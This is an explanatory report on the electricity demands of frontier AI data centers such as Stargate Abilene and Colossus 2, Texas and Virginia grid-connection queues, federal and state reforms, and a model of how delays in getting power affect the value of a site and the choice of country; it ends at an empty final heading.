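# How electricity limits affect where AI compute is built and how it can be governed

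## What does a frontier AI data center need, and where are the largest ones?

An artificial intelligence (AI) data center is a building, or a group of neighboring buildings, that houses specialized chips for training and running AI models. The largest ones can each draw as much electricity as a mid-sized city. Most of the big ones are in the United States, and five American companies own most of the world's AI chips. The chips and data centers that train and run the most capable models are called frontier compute.

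Electricity has become a bottleneck for the companies that build these sites, because many utilities cannot connect such a large customer for years. Many proposals for overseeing AI rely on frontier compute being concentrated in a few large, conspicuous sites, and a shortage of power could change where those sites are and how many there are.

### One site: Stargate Abilene

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses an eight-building data center campus in Abilene, Texas. Lancium, an energy company, supplied the land and the grid connection. Crusoe, a former cryptocurrency miner, designed and built the data center, and Oracle owns the chips and rents them to OpenAI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an entry in the research group's public data center directory, puts the cost at $31.2 billion.

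Crews started clearing the land in mid-2024. Crusoe (2025) announced in March that it expected the first two buildings to have power by mid-2025 and the other six to be complete by mid-2026. Both dates slipped by a few months. The first building was running in late September 2025, and in September 2026 Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight. Based on how long the earlier buildings took, Epoch AI assumes that the last two started up around November 1, but Oracle has given no date for them.

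Each building can hold up to 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. These are graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that does most AI work. They sit 72 to a rack, a cabinet slightly taller than a person, so a full building has roughly 700 racks. Each rack draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Engineers pack the chips this tightly because the chips exchange data constantly and short connections are fast. Optical fiber connects the racks so that a developer can use a whole building for one model, and more fiber carries data off the campus.

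Almost all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, and at this density fans cannot remove it. Liquid coolant runs through metal plates on top of the chips and passes its heat to a water circuit. Chillers outside the building then release the heat into the air. Abilene's water circulates in a closed loop. The rows of chillers beside each hall are large enough to see from space, which helps outsiders estimate a site's size. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, has no external cooling plant and relies on outside air instead, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*.

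The electricity arrives through two substations, which lower the voltage of the transmission lines to a level the buildings can use. One handles 200 megawatts and the other about a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts). Crusoe also installed gas turbines with a capacity of 360 megawatts, which took 13 months according to *Stargate Abilene*, a profile by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects. Crusoe had described the turbines as backup, but Cleanview thinks they may have been the main supply until the grid connection could grow. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the campus as running on a mix of grid and turbine power.

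The power industry calls a customer of this size a large load, a term that often means 75 megawatts or more. *From Chips to Grids*, a study by the European think tank interface, compares an AI cluster of 100 to 300 megawatts to a power-hungry industrial plant. To get connected, the developer first tells the utility or grid operator the most power it will ever draw at its point of connection, including power for the chips, the cooling and a safety margin. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) calls this figure grid interconnection capacity. The request joins an interconnection queue, where the wait can last years. Engineers model whether the existing lines, transformers and power plants could handle the extra demand in the worst hours of the year, including when a major line fails. If they could not, someone has to build more before the customer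 can take its full supply. The grid also has to match supply to demand from second to second, so a campus that suddenly cuts its demand by several hundred megawatts can disturb everyone else on the network.

Developers can build most AI data centers far from their users. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model takes on the order of ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer. A few uses, such as self-driving cars, are more sensitive to delay, but for training models and for most chat, developers can build wherever there is power and a fiber line. An electricity shortage can therefore change where data centers are built.

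### From chips to megawatts

Training builds a model by adjusting it over vast amounts of data. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Both consist of simple arithmetic at enormous scale, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with decimals. A recent frontier model takes around 10^26 FLOP to train, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), and a chatbot reply takes something like 10^14. One training run therefore takes as much computation as about a trillion replies. ChatGPT's roughly one billion weekly users would reach that total after about a thousand replies each.

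FLOP measure the size of a job, and FLOP per second measure the speed of a machine. Abilene's chips can perform about 2 × 10^21 low-precision (8-bit) operations per second at their peak. At that rate, the campus could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 14 hours. Real runs take longer because chips spend time waiting for data, some of the arithmetic needs higher precision, and a site usually divides its chips among many jobs.

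Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip released in 2022. Epoch AI bases the conversion on each chip's peak speed in 8-bit calculations, which gives Abilene 1,019,000 H100-equivalents. The unit is convenient but rough, because two chips with the same rated speed can perform quite differently on a real task.

Training and inference also load the electricity supply differently. Smith and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory assume that in 2030 training servers will run at 80 percent of their computing capability on average and inference servers at only 20 percent, because the number of requests varies. Companies need large amounts of compute for both. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development. Experiments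 and abandoned models, rather than final training runs, use most of the research and development half.

Power, measured in megawatts, is the rate at which a site draws electricity. Energy, measured in megawatt-hours, is the amount it uses over time. A site that draws 100 megawatts for ten hours uses 1,000 megawatt-hours. Grids tend to run short of power before they run short of energy, because lines and plants with spare capacity on a mild night may have none on a hot afternoon.

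Power figures also differ in which equipment they cover, and the chips account for less than half of what a data center draws. Colossus 2, a site in Memphis, Tennessee, that belongs to SpaceXAI (the company Elon Musk founded as xAI), is a useful example because a stock market filing by its parent, SpaceX, gave both a chip count and a power figure for the first batch of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, that batch had about 110,000 GB200 chips and 210 megawatts of "compute power", which Epoch AI takes to mean the power of the servers. Epoch AI has also published typical power ratios between one level of equipment and the next, which we can use to estimate the figures for the other levels.

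| What is included | Calculation | Power |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs alone | 210 ÷ 1.53 | 137 MW |
| Servers: GPUs plus the processors, storage and links around them | from the filing | 210 MW |
| All IT equipment, including network switches between servers | 210 × 1.14 | 239 MW |
| Whole facility at peak, including cooling and electrical losses | 239 × 1.4 | 335 MW |

The batch amounts to 278,000 H100-equivalents, so every 10,000 need 8.6 megawatts for the IT equipment alone, or 12 megawatts for the whole facility. A rough rule is 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100-equivalents. This holds for recent Nvidia chips, but less efficient chips need more power for the same computing capacity.

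Crusoe advertises its Abilene campus as 1.2 gigawatts, while Epoch AI lists the same eight buildings at 824 megawatts. The figures differ because Crusoe counts the whole facility and Epoch AI counts only the IT equipment. Using the same ratios as above, 824 megawatts of IT equipment corresponds to a facility of about 1,154 megawatts (824 × 1.4), close to Crusoe's figure. If the whole campus ran at 70 percent of capacity, the middle of the range that Epoch AI considers typical, it would use about 7 million megawatt-hours a year. All US data centers used 192 million megawatt-hours in 2024, according to Smith and colleagues.

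### The largest sites

Epoch AI's directory listed these as the five largest operating data centers by IT power in late 2026. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and are within about 10 kilometers of each other.

| Site | State | Chip owner | IT power now | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
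| New Carlisle | Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

The ranking of these sites is less certain than their approximate size. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, about four in five of the group's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and the top two sites differ by less than that. In early November, the same chart still ranked New Carlisle first and put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. Epoch AI also infers some of the capacity from the pace of construction. Oracle has confirmed 618 of Abilene's 824 megawatts, and Epoch AI counts the two newest buildings at New Carlisle as running because enough months have passed since their roofs went on.

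New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but less compute, because Amazon uses its own Trainium2 chips there, which perform less computation per watt.

Ranked by planned size, the largest sites are Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin (2,263 megawatts, due for completion in 2028), New Carlisle (1,925 megawatts) and an OpenAI site in New Mexico (1,750 megawatts). Epoch AI includes a planned site only once construction has begun, but plans still change after that. For example, OpenAI meant to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but moved the added capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took on the 900-megawatt site next door. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024.

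China's known sites are far smaller. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* listed a Huawei data center at Wuhu with 197 megawatts of IT power and one at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, with 170. Horinger has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, so 10,000 of them take 21 megawatts there, more than double the figure in Memphis. Outsiders can judge a data center's electricity supply much better than its contents. In a single revision, Epoch AI changed its view of which chips were at Wuhu and cut its estimate of the site's compute from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, while its power estimate moved by 2 megawatts.

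The directory covers 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, or 20.4 gigawatts with cooling and other overheads. The top five sites account for 28 percent of the IT power. In September, when the directory had 86 sites, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 44 percent of global AI compute. The rest is presumably spread over smaller sites, which are harder to find, and large ones that nobody has catalogued yet. The few biggest campuses therefore hold well under half of all AI chips.

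### Who holds the compute

AI compute is much more concentrated by country than by site. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026, using customs records, that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. A much-cited estimate from May 2025 gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15 percent. The difference doesn't show that either country's share fell, because the earlier estimate used Epoch AI's database of known computing clusters, which is less complete than trade data.

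AI compute is also not always located in its owner's country. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), but that count excludes smuggled chips and any compute Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, roughly a third of China's total, but the range is very wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

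The five big American data center operators, known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), owned 71 percent of global AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter of the global total, mostly in chips of its own design. Ownership became more concentrated while these companies were already struggling to get enough electricity.

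Developers of frontier models often rent their hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use, and Anthropic rents part of Colossus 2 from SpaceXAI, a direct competitor. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 are that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million, though DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Together these are about a third of the world total of 17.1 million given by Stanford HAI (2026), the university's AI institute, so most AI chips were being used for something other than frontier work.

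The supply chain is most concentrated at the chip stage. Nvidia accounts for over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all leading AI chips, including Nvidia's.

### Compute governance and the question of power

Compute governance means monitoring or restricting AI development through the chips and data centers it needs. For instance, a government might inspect large data centers, limit who can buy advanced chips, or require reports from anyone whose training run exceeds a compute threshold, meaning a set amount of FLOP or cluster capacity. Compute is an appealing target because it is physical. Inspectors can count the chips in a data center, and a campus with its own gigawatt substation can't easily be moved across a border the way a model or algorithm can on a hard drive. Compute also passes through chokepoints, which are stages with so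 few suppliers or owners that whoever controls them also controls the later stages.

Scarce electricity could break up some of the concentration that makes compute governable. A developer that cannot get a gigawatt from the grid in one place can build its own power plant, spread the training of one model over several distant sites, or move the project to another country. Any of these might leave overseers with more places to watch, or with places outside their reach. The effect may differ between data centers, chipmaking and chip ownership. A power shortage directly affects where data centers are built and how large each can get. It has no obvious effect on how many companies can make an advanced chip, and so far it has not weakened the hyperscalers' control of existing chips.

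## How long does a large data center wait for a grid connection?

Developers can build a data center faster than utilities can extend the grid to it. At Abilene, the first building was running about 15 months after land clearing began. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in 2025 that a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies.

The wait depends heavily on location. The IEA gives waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia and up to ten in the Netherlands. In Texas, the official timetable implies roughly one and a half to six years for a project that isn't already well advanced. These figures are rough because US grid operators mostly publish how much power developers have requested, and rarely how long each developer waited for it.

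### From application to energization

The connection process in Texas is unusually well documented. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, used to study each large load separately. Under rules that took effect in July 2026, it studies many together, starting with a group called Batch Zero. Other grids set different deadlines and deposits but go through broadly the same stages.

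A developer applies to the local utility that owns the wires, and the utility passes the request to ERCOT. The developer has to supply the site's location, its peak demand, and a computer model of how the data center would behave during a disturbance, such as a sudden dip in voltage. By August, ERCOT (2026) had reviewed 290 of these models and found about 18 percent acceptable on the first try. Developers get 24 days to fix a faulty model, and a project that misses the deadline drops out of the batch.

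In *ERCOT Update*, ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas (2026), told the Texas Senate that projects in the batch study must also post financial security of $50,000 per megawatt, which is $50 million for a one-gigawatt campus. They need a claim to the land too, though an option to buy it is enough. Depending on how they qualify, projects that want priority may also have to declare that they have a confirmed customer, signed construction contracts, and orders for any equipment that takes 18 months or more to arrive.

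ERCOT uses this evidence to sort the projects. A base load is far enough along that the study takes its demand as given. A studied load gets whatever the grid can still support after that. According to ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026), this may be all of its request, part of it, or nothing until a later batch. All other projects wait for a future study.

Under the original timetable, the Batch Zero study would have taken seven months, from early September 2026 to April 9, 2027. It would have given each studied load a separate allowance for every year from 2028 to 2032. A project that qualified in July 2026 could therefore expect its first power about 18 months later at the earliest, and might not get all of it until 2032. ERCOT has since said it will miss the April date.

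The allowances stretch over so many years because grid upgrades are slow. Before building a new line, the utility has to choose a route, acquire land rights and get permits. In June, ERCOT (2026) was reviewing proposals for new transmission worth $22.5 billion, on top of $12.1 billion it had already endorsed that year.

Transformers are another common cause of delay. A large campus needs several big ones, and manufacturers build them to order. The IEA reported in 2025 that waits for transformers and cables had doubled in three years. A developer can shorten this part of the wait by ordering before it knows whether the grid can serve the site, but it then risks owning expensive equipment that it has nowhere to connect.

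Before a site can switch on, ERCOT also has to check that the grid would stay stable with the newest loads and power plants attached. It runs this check every quarter. A project that makes the August 1 cutoff can start up in the first quarter of the next year, so this step adds at least five months, although construction can continue in the meantime. Sites then build up to full power gradually. The 17 projects that had cleared every step but the final approval by August 2026 planned to reach their combined peak of 6.6 gigawatts over five years.

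On this timetable, studies and checks take about a year, and construction can take several years. The old process added more delay because ERCOT had designed it for a queue of 40 to 50 projects, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy, grid regulators are close*. ERCOT received 225 new requests in 2025 and 198 in the first three months of 2026.

### Loads and generators wait in separate queues

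Power plants also apply for grid connections, in a separate queue. In Texas the two queues are similar in capacity, which makes their figures easy to confuse. At the end of June 2026, ERCOT was tracking about 474 gigawatts of large loads and 463 gigawatts of generators and batteries. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reported that 1,800 projects were awaiting study under the large-load process. ERCOT's chart from late July shows 688 large loads, while its generator queue had 1,949 requests.

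The same confusion affects a widely repeated wait of 55 months. The magazine Works in Progress gives 55 months as the median wait for a power plant, up from less than 20 months in 2005. Epoch AI has used the number for requests above 200 megawatts, which makes it sound like the wait for a large data center. Its figure is most likely the same statistic, and if so, it doesn't directly measure how long data centers wait.

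There is no national survey of data centers and other large loads comparable to *Queued Up*, a yearly survey by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that is the best source on generators. *Queued Up* measures the time from a plant's first request until it starts commercial operation, so the wait includes the years its owner spends on financing and construction. At the end of 2024, about 2,300 gigawatts of generation and storage were waiting across the United States. Most of it will probably never be built, since only about 13 percent of the capacity that entered the queues between 2000 and 2019 was running by the end of 2024.

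The generator queue still matters to data center developers. A grid with too few power plants can't serve a new gigawatt campus, even if it has plenty of wires, and a developer that builds its own plant usually has to join the queue to sell power to the grid. Carbon Direct's *AI Meets the Grid* found that generators in the parts of Texas and the mid-Atlantic where data centers are growing fastest had been waiting three to four years. The queue is also changing to suit data centers. Interconnection.fyi's *Colocation in ERCOT Evolves, Virginia Fast Track, and More* (2026) counted 14 gigawatts of new generator requests in Texas in two weeks, nearly all of them for gas plants.

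### How much of the Texas queue is real?

Large-load requests in Texas grew more than sevenfold in 18 months.

| Date | Large-load requests tracked by ERCOT |
|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 63 GW |
| November 2025 | 226 GW |
| December 2025 | 239 GW |
| March 26, 2026 | 410 GW |
| April 2026 | 446 GW |
| May 2026 | 438 GW |
| June 2026 | 474 GW |
| July 28, 2026 | 498 GW |

The December figure comes from ERCOT's *Report on Existing and Potential Electric System Constraints and Needs* (2025), and the March figure from ERCOT's *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update* (2026). The July figure is the sum of the categories in Vegas's chart of which projects qualified for Batch Zero. The starting point fits with Hobbs's December 2025 briefing to ERCOT's board. That briefing, *System Planning and Weatherization Update*, reported a 270 percent rise since January, which implies that the year began with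 61 to 65 gigawatts.

Data centers accounted for about 90 percent of the June total, or roughly 427 gigawatts. That is 21 times the combined power of all 99 sites in Epoch AI's directory of large AI data centers. Demand on the whole Texas grid has never exceeded 85.5 gigawatts.

Very little of this demand has materialized so far. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) gives March figures for projects approved to switch on and for the power they were drawing, and ERCOT's operational overview gives the corresponding figures for June.

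| | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | 410 GW | 474 GW |
| Approved to energize | 9.0 GW (2.2% of requests) | 8.9 GW (1.9%) |
| Operating | 3.9 GW (0.9% of requests) | 4.0 GW (0.8%) |

In March, about 1 gigawatt was in use for every 100 gigawatts that developers had requested. Over the next three months, requests grew by 64 gigawatts, while operating load grew by 0.08 gigawatts. The operating figure also includes cryptocurrency mines and factories, so the load from data centers alone was smaller.

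ERCOT measures operating load by adding up each site's highest demand during the month. Some of its documents, such as the April newsletter (ERCOT, 2026), also give a figure of 5.9 gigawatts, which is based on the highest demand each site has ever reached.

These percentages aren't success rates, because most of the requests were less than a year old and even a serious project would still have been in the middle of its studies. To allow for this, we can compare the 4.0 gigawatts operating in June 2026 with the 63 gigawatts in the queue at the end of 2024, which gives about 6 percent. That comparison is still rough, because some of the operating sites were running before 2025 and some of the older requests were for power in the 2030s. Operating load normally lags approved load because a campus opens one building at a time.

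### Duplicate and speculative requests

A developer that needs one gigawatt rarely knows which utility can deliver it first. Applying costs much less than a delay, so the developer may apply in five places and build wherever it can connect first. The queues then show five gigawatts of demand instead of one. Two developers competing for the same tenant can also each file a request for a campus that only one will build. Other applicants have no tenant and hope that a place in the queue will make their land more valuable.

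ERCOT can't tell exactly how much of its queue is speculative or duplicative. Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (August 2026) cites experts who think a substantial portion is. In April, 321 of the 446 gigawatts in the queue had no studies on file, which is consistent with their view.

In Batch Zero, the first serious test of these projects, 315 projects with a combined 274 gigawatts had failed to qualify by late July because they lacked a suitable study, and 47 more with 20 gigawatts had failed to submit a computer model. About 205 gigawatts remained, or 41 percent of the total. The share was much smaller at Oncor, the utility that serves the Dallas area, where Utility Dive reported that about 44 gigawatts qualified out of a pipeline of nearly 300.

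Even the remaining 205 gigawatts is 2.4 times the state's record peak demand, so it must still include many projects that nobody will build. The deposit probably doesn't discourage large companies much. The developer of a campus the size of Abilene would have to post about $60 million, or 0.2 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of Abilene's cost. That could deter a landowner with no tenant, but a hyperscaler could easily afford to hold places at several sites.

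Rule changes can also inflate a queue. The Texas queue grew by 178 gigawatts in the first three months of 2026, just as ERCOT was preparing to study requests in batches instead of individually. Developers had good reason to apply before the new process began, so some of that growth probably reflects the deadline rather than new plans for AI.

A queue shows where developers would like to build and how much work the grid's engineers face, but not how many data centers will exist in five years or how long a typical one will wait. Planners also struggle to predict demand. ERCOT's preliminary forecast in April 2026 had peak demand reaching 368 gigawatts by 2032, more than four times the record, but ERCOT said this was probably too high.

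Connection requests for data centers that are never built still delay other projects, because engineers have to study each request and each one makes the grid look fuller than it is. If one of these data centers appears to use up the last spare capacity on a line, the next applicant may have to wait for an upgrade that nobody needs.

### Virginia and other regions

Northern Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centers. Its main utility, Dominion Energy, has roughly 70 gigawatts of data center projects at some stage of contracting. The contracts range from early agreements, under which Dominion only designs a substation, to full contracts for electricity service. This total is somewhat firmer than the Texas total because every project has a signed agreement, but the early agreements commit developers to little.

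Virginia is in the territory of PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States, which covers all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. Unlike ERCOT, PJM doesn't keep a central queue of large loads. Its member utilities take the requests and send PJM their demand forecasts, which makes duplicate requests across the region hard to spot.

PJM is also short of power plants. It holds auctions in which plant owners commit to having capacity available in a future year. In the December 2025 auction, which covered the year starting in June 2027, the price hit its legal cap of about $333 per megawatt per day, and PJM still fell 6.6 gigawatts short of its reliability target. The target includes a reserve for extreme conditions, so missing it doesn't mean there will be blackouts. But with this shortfall, a new transmission line alone wouldn't be enough to serve every data center that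 wants to connect.

The problem extends well beyond these two regions. According to Fortune, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation expects summer peak demand to grow by 224 gigawatts over ten years. That is 69 percent more growth than it projected a year earlier, mainly because of new AI data centers. Such forecasts rely partly on utility reports, so they can include some of the same speculative projects.

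The IEA reports waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia and ten in the Netherlands. These are the worst cases in crowded areas, and a site with spare capacity at a nearby substation could connect much sooner. But for a company that wants its chips running within two years, even a five-year wait, half the Dutch maximum, would rule out a site that depends entirely on a new grid connection.

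### Which reforms are in force?

In October 2025, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to consider national reforms for connecting large loads to the interstate transmission system. FERC regulates that system, but states and their utilities have traditionally decided how customers connect. In April 2026, FERC (2026) promised to act by the end of June.

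On June 18, FERC (2026) issued "show cause" orders to PJM and the other grid operators under its authority instead of writing a national rule. Each order requires the operator either to justify its current rules or to propose better ones. The law firm Willkie (2026) notes that the orders give detailed guidance on what FERC expects and that this approach carries less risk of litigation than a single rule would. Any faster connections will depend on what each operator proposes and what FERC accepts, so the results could differ by region.

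Several narrower federal changes came earlier:

- In December 2025, FERC told PJM to write clear rules for data centers that sit next to a power plant and agree to limit what they draw from the grid. An existing plant can't take its capacity away from other customers until any necessary grid upgrades are finished, as JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads* explains.
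- In January 2026, FERC approved a separate process for very large loads in the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the Great Plains.
- In June 2026, FERC accepted a fast track for power plants in PJM. Troutman Energy Report describes it as open to a limited number of projects that can add a lot of capacity quickly. It doesn't cover loads, though data centers would benefit from the extra supply.

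FERC's orders don't apply to ERCOT, because the Texas grid is almost entirely separate from those of other states. The state's Public Utility Commission approved the batch process the same day FERC issued its orders, and the new rules took effect on July 11. A state law also requires large customers to disclose whether they have similar requests elsewhere in Texas. According to Latitude Media, the commission has until December 2026 to finish the disclosure rules. Disclosure should expose duplicate requests within Texas, but developers wouldn't have to report requests in other states, such as Ohio.

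On August 3, soon after Texas began using the batch process, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center seeking a connection, citing concerns about energy, water and public money. ERCOT paused the Batch Zero study and stopped approving data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. This held up 17 projects that had passed every technical test and needed only final approval. Smaller sites could still connect, but a frontier AI campus needs far more than 75 megawatts.

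ERCOT continued with some of the preparation. On September 3, it told utilities which projects had conditionally qualified, according to ERCOT's *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026). Developers must now support their declarations with documents such as purchase orders and construction contracts, and ERCOT can inspect some of the sites. Any project that fails the check or doesn't respond loses its place in the batch. ERCOT is scheduled to file the audit results on December 10, 2026, a week before the commission meets to discuss them. As of August, it had no new date for finishing the study that will determine how much power developers can have.

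## How much does the wait for power decide where data centers are built?

A developer facing a long wait for a grid connection can accept the delay, build its own power plant, or look for a site that can connect sooner. The best choice depends on how much the delay costs compared with other differences between sites, such as electricity prices and taxes.

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimated these costs in *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank. They modeled the finances of the same 100-megawatt data center in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States. They found that the biggest factor was time to power, the time from a project's approval until its chips first run on reliable electricity.

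### What does a year's delay cost?

The imaginary data center uses Nvidia's GB200 chips, as Abilene does. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add up its income and costs over 12 years, plus an estimate of what the business would be worth at the end. They discount future money by 6 percent a year after inflation, their rough estimate of what large technology companies pay for capital. The result, the site's life-cycle value, is about $10 billion in the United States.

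In the model, each chip initially rents for $10 an hour and is busy 70 percent of the time. Rental prices fall as newer chips come out, and the operator replaces the chips every four years. A full site initially earns nearly $200 million a month, and income is the same in every country. Costs include chips, construction, cooling, electricity, maintenance, staff and taxes. For each country, the researchers average two versions of the project. In one, the developer waits for a grid connection. In the other, it starts on bridge power, which is on-site generation used only until the grid connection arrives.

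They then changed one thing at a time and recorded how much value a US site would lose.

| Change | Loss in life-cycle value |
|---|---|
| 18-month delay | $877 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| State tax breaks end | $338 million |
| Electricity price rises 50% | $221 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
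| 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan, with buyers bearing 60% of it | $172 million |
| On-site turbines double in price (bridge power version only) | $168 million |
| Federal tax break for new equipment ends | $61 million |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one | $60 million |
| Natural gas price doubles (bridge power version only) | $20 million |

Electricity prices have a fairly small effect on where data centers are built because the chips cost so much. Chips and other IT equipment make up about 70 percent of the upfront cost in the data behind the model, while electricity costs equal less than 5 percent of a US site's revenue. IT equipment also costs about the same everywhere, so cheap land or labor doesn't help much. India has much lower construction costs than the United States but ranks below it because projects there take longer.

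In the model, a delay postpones income rather than eliminating it, and the developer can also buy its chips later. This is why the $543 million loss may look small for a site that could earn over $2 billion in its first full year. Postponing $10 billion by a year at a 6 percent discount rate reduces its value by about $570 million, so discounting alone explains nearly all of the loss.

A real delay could cost a frontier developer much more than the $543 million. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a company with more chips running can train better models, win more customers and use those models to help develop the next ones, and the $543 million doesn't include these advantages. A company that borrows at higher rates than the big technology firms would also lose more, and it could lose its financing during a long delay.

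### How much more would a developer pay for power?

We can use these figures to work out how much more a developer should be willing to pay for electricity to start a year sooner. A 25 percent price rise costs the site $110 million, a 50 percent rise $221 million and a 100 percent rise $441 million, or about $4.4 million for each percentage point.

A one-year delay costs $543 million, as much as a 123 percent rise in the price of electricity (543 ÷ 4.41). The model's base price for the United States is 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $75 per megawatt-hour. The developer would therefore break even by paying about 2.2 times the base price, or about $167 per megawatt-hour, to avoid the delay. The same calculation works for the other delays.

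| Delay avoided | Break-even price, as a multiple of the base price | Break-even price per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 | $105 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | $135 |
| 1 year | 2.2 | $167 |
| 18 months | 3.0 | $224 |

The last two rows assume that losses stay proportional even when the price more than doubles. The losses from delay also rise a little unevenly because the model groups cash flows by year. Moving the opening date by a month can push billions of dollars of chip purchases into the next year, so a six-month delay costs more than half as much as a one-year delay.

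Rabobank, a Dutch bank, estimates that on-site power costs $100 to $165 per megawatt-hour, compared with $90 to $95 for grid alternatives. Even $165 is just below the one-year break-even price. A US developer can expect to save about a year by using on-site power, since Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate 18 months to first operation with on-site power and 30 months with a grid connection.

The break-even price of $167 assumes that the developer pays the higher price for the life of the site. If it needs bridge power for only one year, it can afford far more. A 100-megawatt site running at full load uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year, so the developer could pay roughly $620 extra per megawatt-hour before spending the $543 million. This ignores taxes and discounting, and turbines that run for only a year would cost far more per megawatt-hour than in Rabobank's figures. Still, it helps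 explain why companies install expensive generators they plan to use only briefly.

Waiting for a grid connection also carries risks that the average wait doesn't reflect. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip and data center research firm, developers often have to post large deposits or promise to pay for power whether or not they use it. The utility sometimes faces no penalty for connecting them late.

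### Which countries are fastest?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that most of the ten countries take two to three years to get a data center from approval to first operation. They give these figures for the two fastest countries and three of the slower ones:

| Country | Months to first operation |
|---|---|
| UAE | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
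| Germany | 42 |

The US figure has the best evidence. The researchers took 20 American sites from Epoch AI's directory and measured the time from each site's start date to its actual or planned opening. Sites that relied mainly on their own generators averaged 13 months, and sites that relied on the grid averaged 25. The researchers raised these averages to 18 and 30 months, because queues have grown and the directory may favor unusually fast projects, and then averaged the two. The figure applies to places where companies are building, such as Texas, and would be too optimistic for California.

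The evidence is thinner outside the United States, and the researchers have moderate to low confidence in all their estimates there. The UAE figure depends heavily on Epoch AI's forecast for one unfinished campus. The estimate for grid-connected sites in India is based mainly on two projects by the same company.

The model ranks the UAE first for life-cycle value, the United States second and Germany last, but changing build times by a few months can alter the order. The United States would overtake the UAE if its projects were finished nine months sooner, and would fall to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India, if they took a year longer. India would rise from fifth to second if it could build a year faster. The default ranking leaves out the effects of the war in the Gulf.

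The ranking changes so easily because the top countries are close together. The UAE leads the United States by 3.5 percent. Finland, Canada and India must be within about 5.5 percent of the United States, because a one-year delay is enough to put the US behind them. A 5 percent rise in revenue would add 8.5 percent to a US site's value, so a location with stronger demand could make up for a slower start.

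The model has other limits:

- Its site has about a tenth of Abilene's capacity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect similar economics at a gigawatt, since most costs grow in proportion to size. The wait may not stay the same, though, because a gigawatt campus is more likely to need new transmission lines and power plants.
- The timelines leave out the search for a site and the early planning and permits, which could be slower in some countries than in others.
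- Companies keep many of the relevant costs and contract prices private, so the researchers had to estimate them from public sources and interviews.

The model also calculates where a data center would be most valuable, but companies don't necessarily build there. The UAE ranks first, while the five largest operating sites are all in the United States. Speed clearly affects the returns, but we can't tell from the model how much it influenced where existing data centers were built.

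### Is electricity the main limit on AI?

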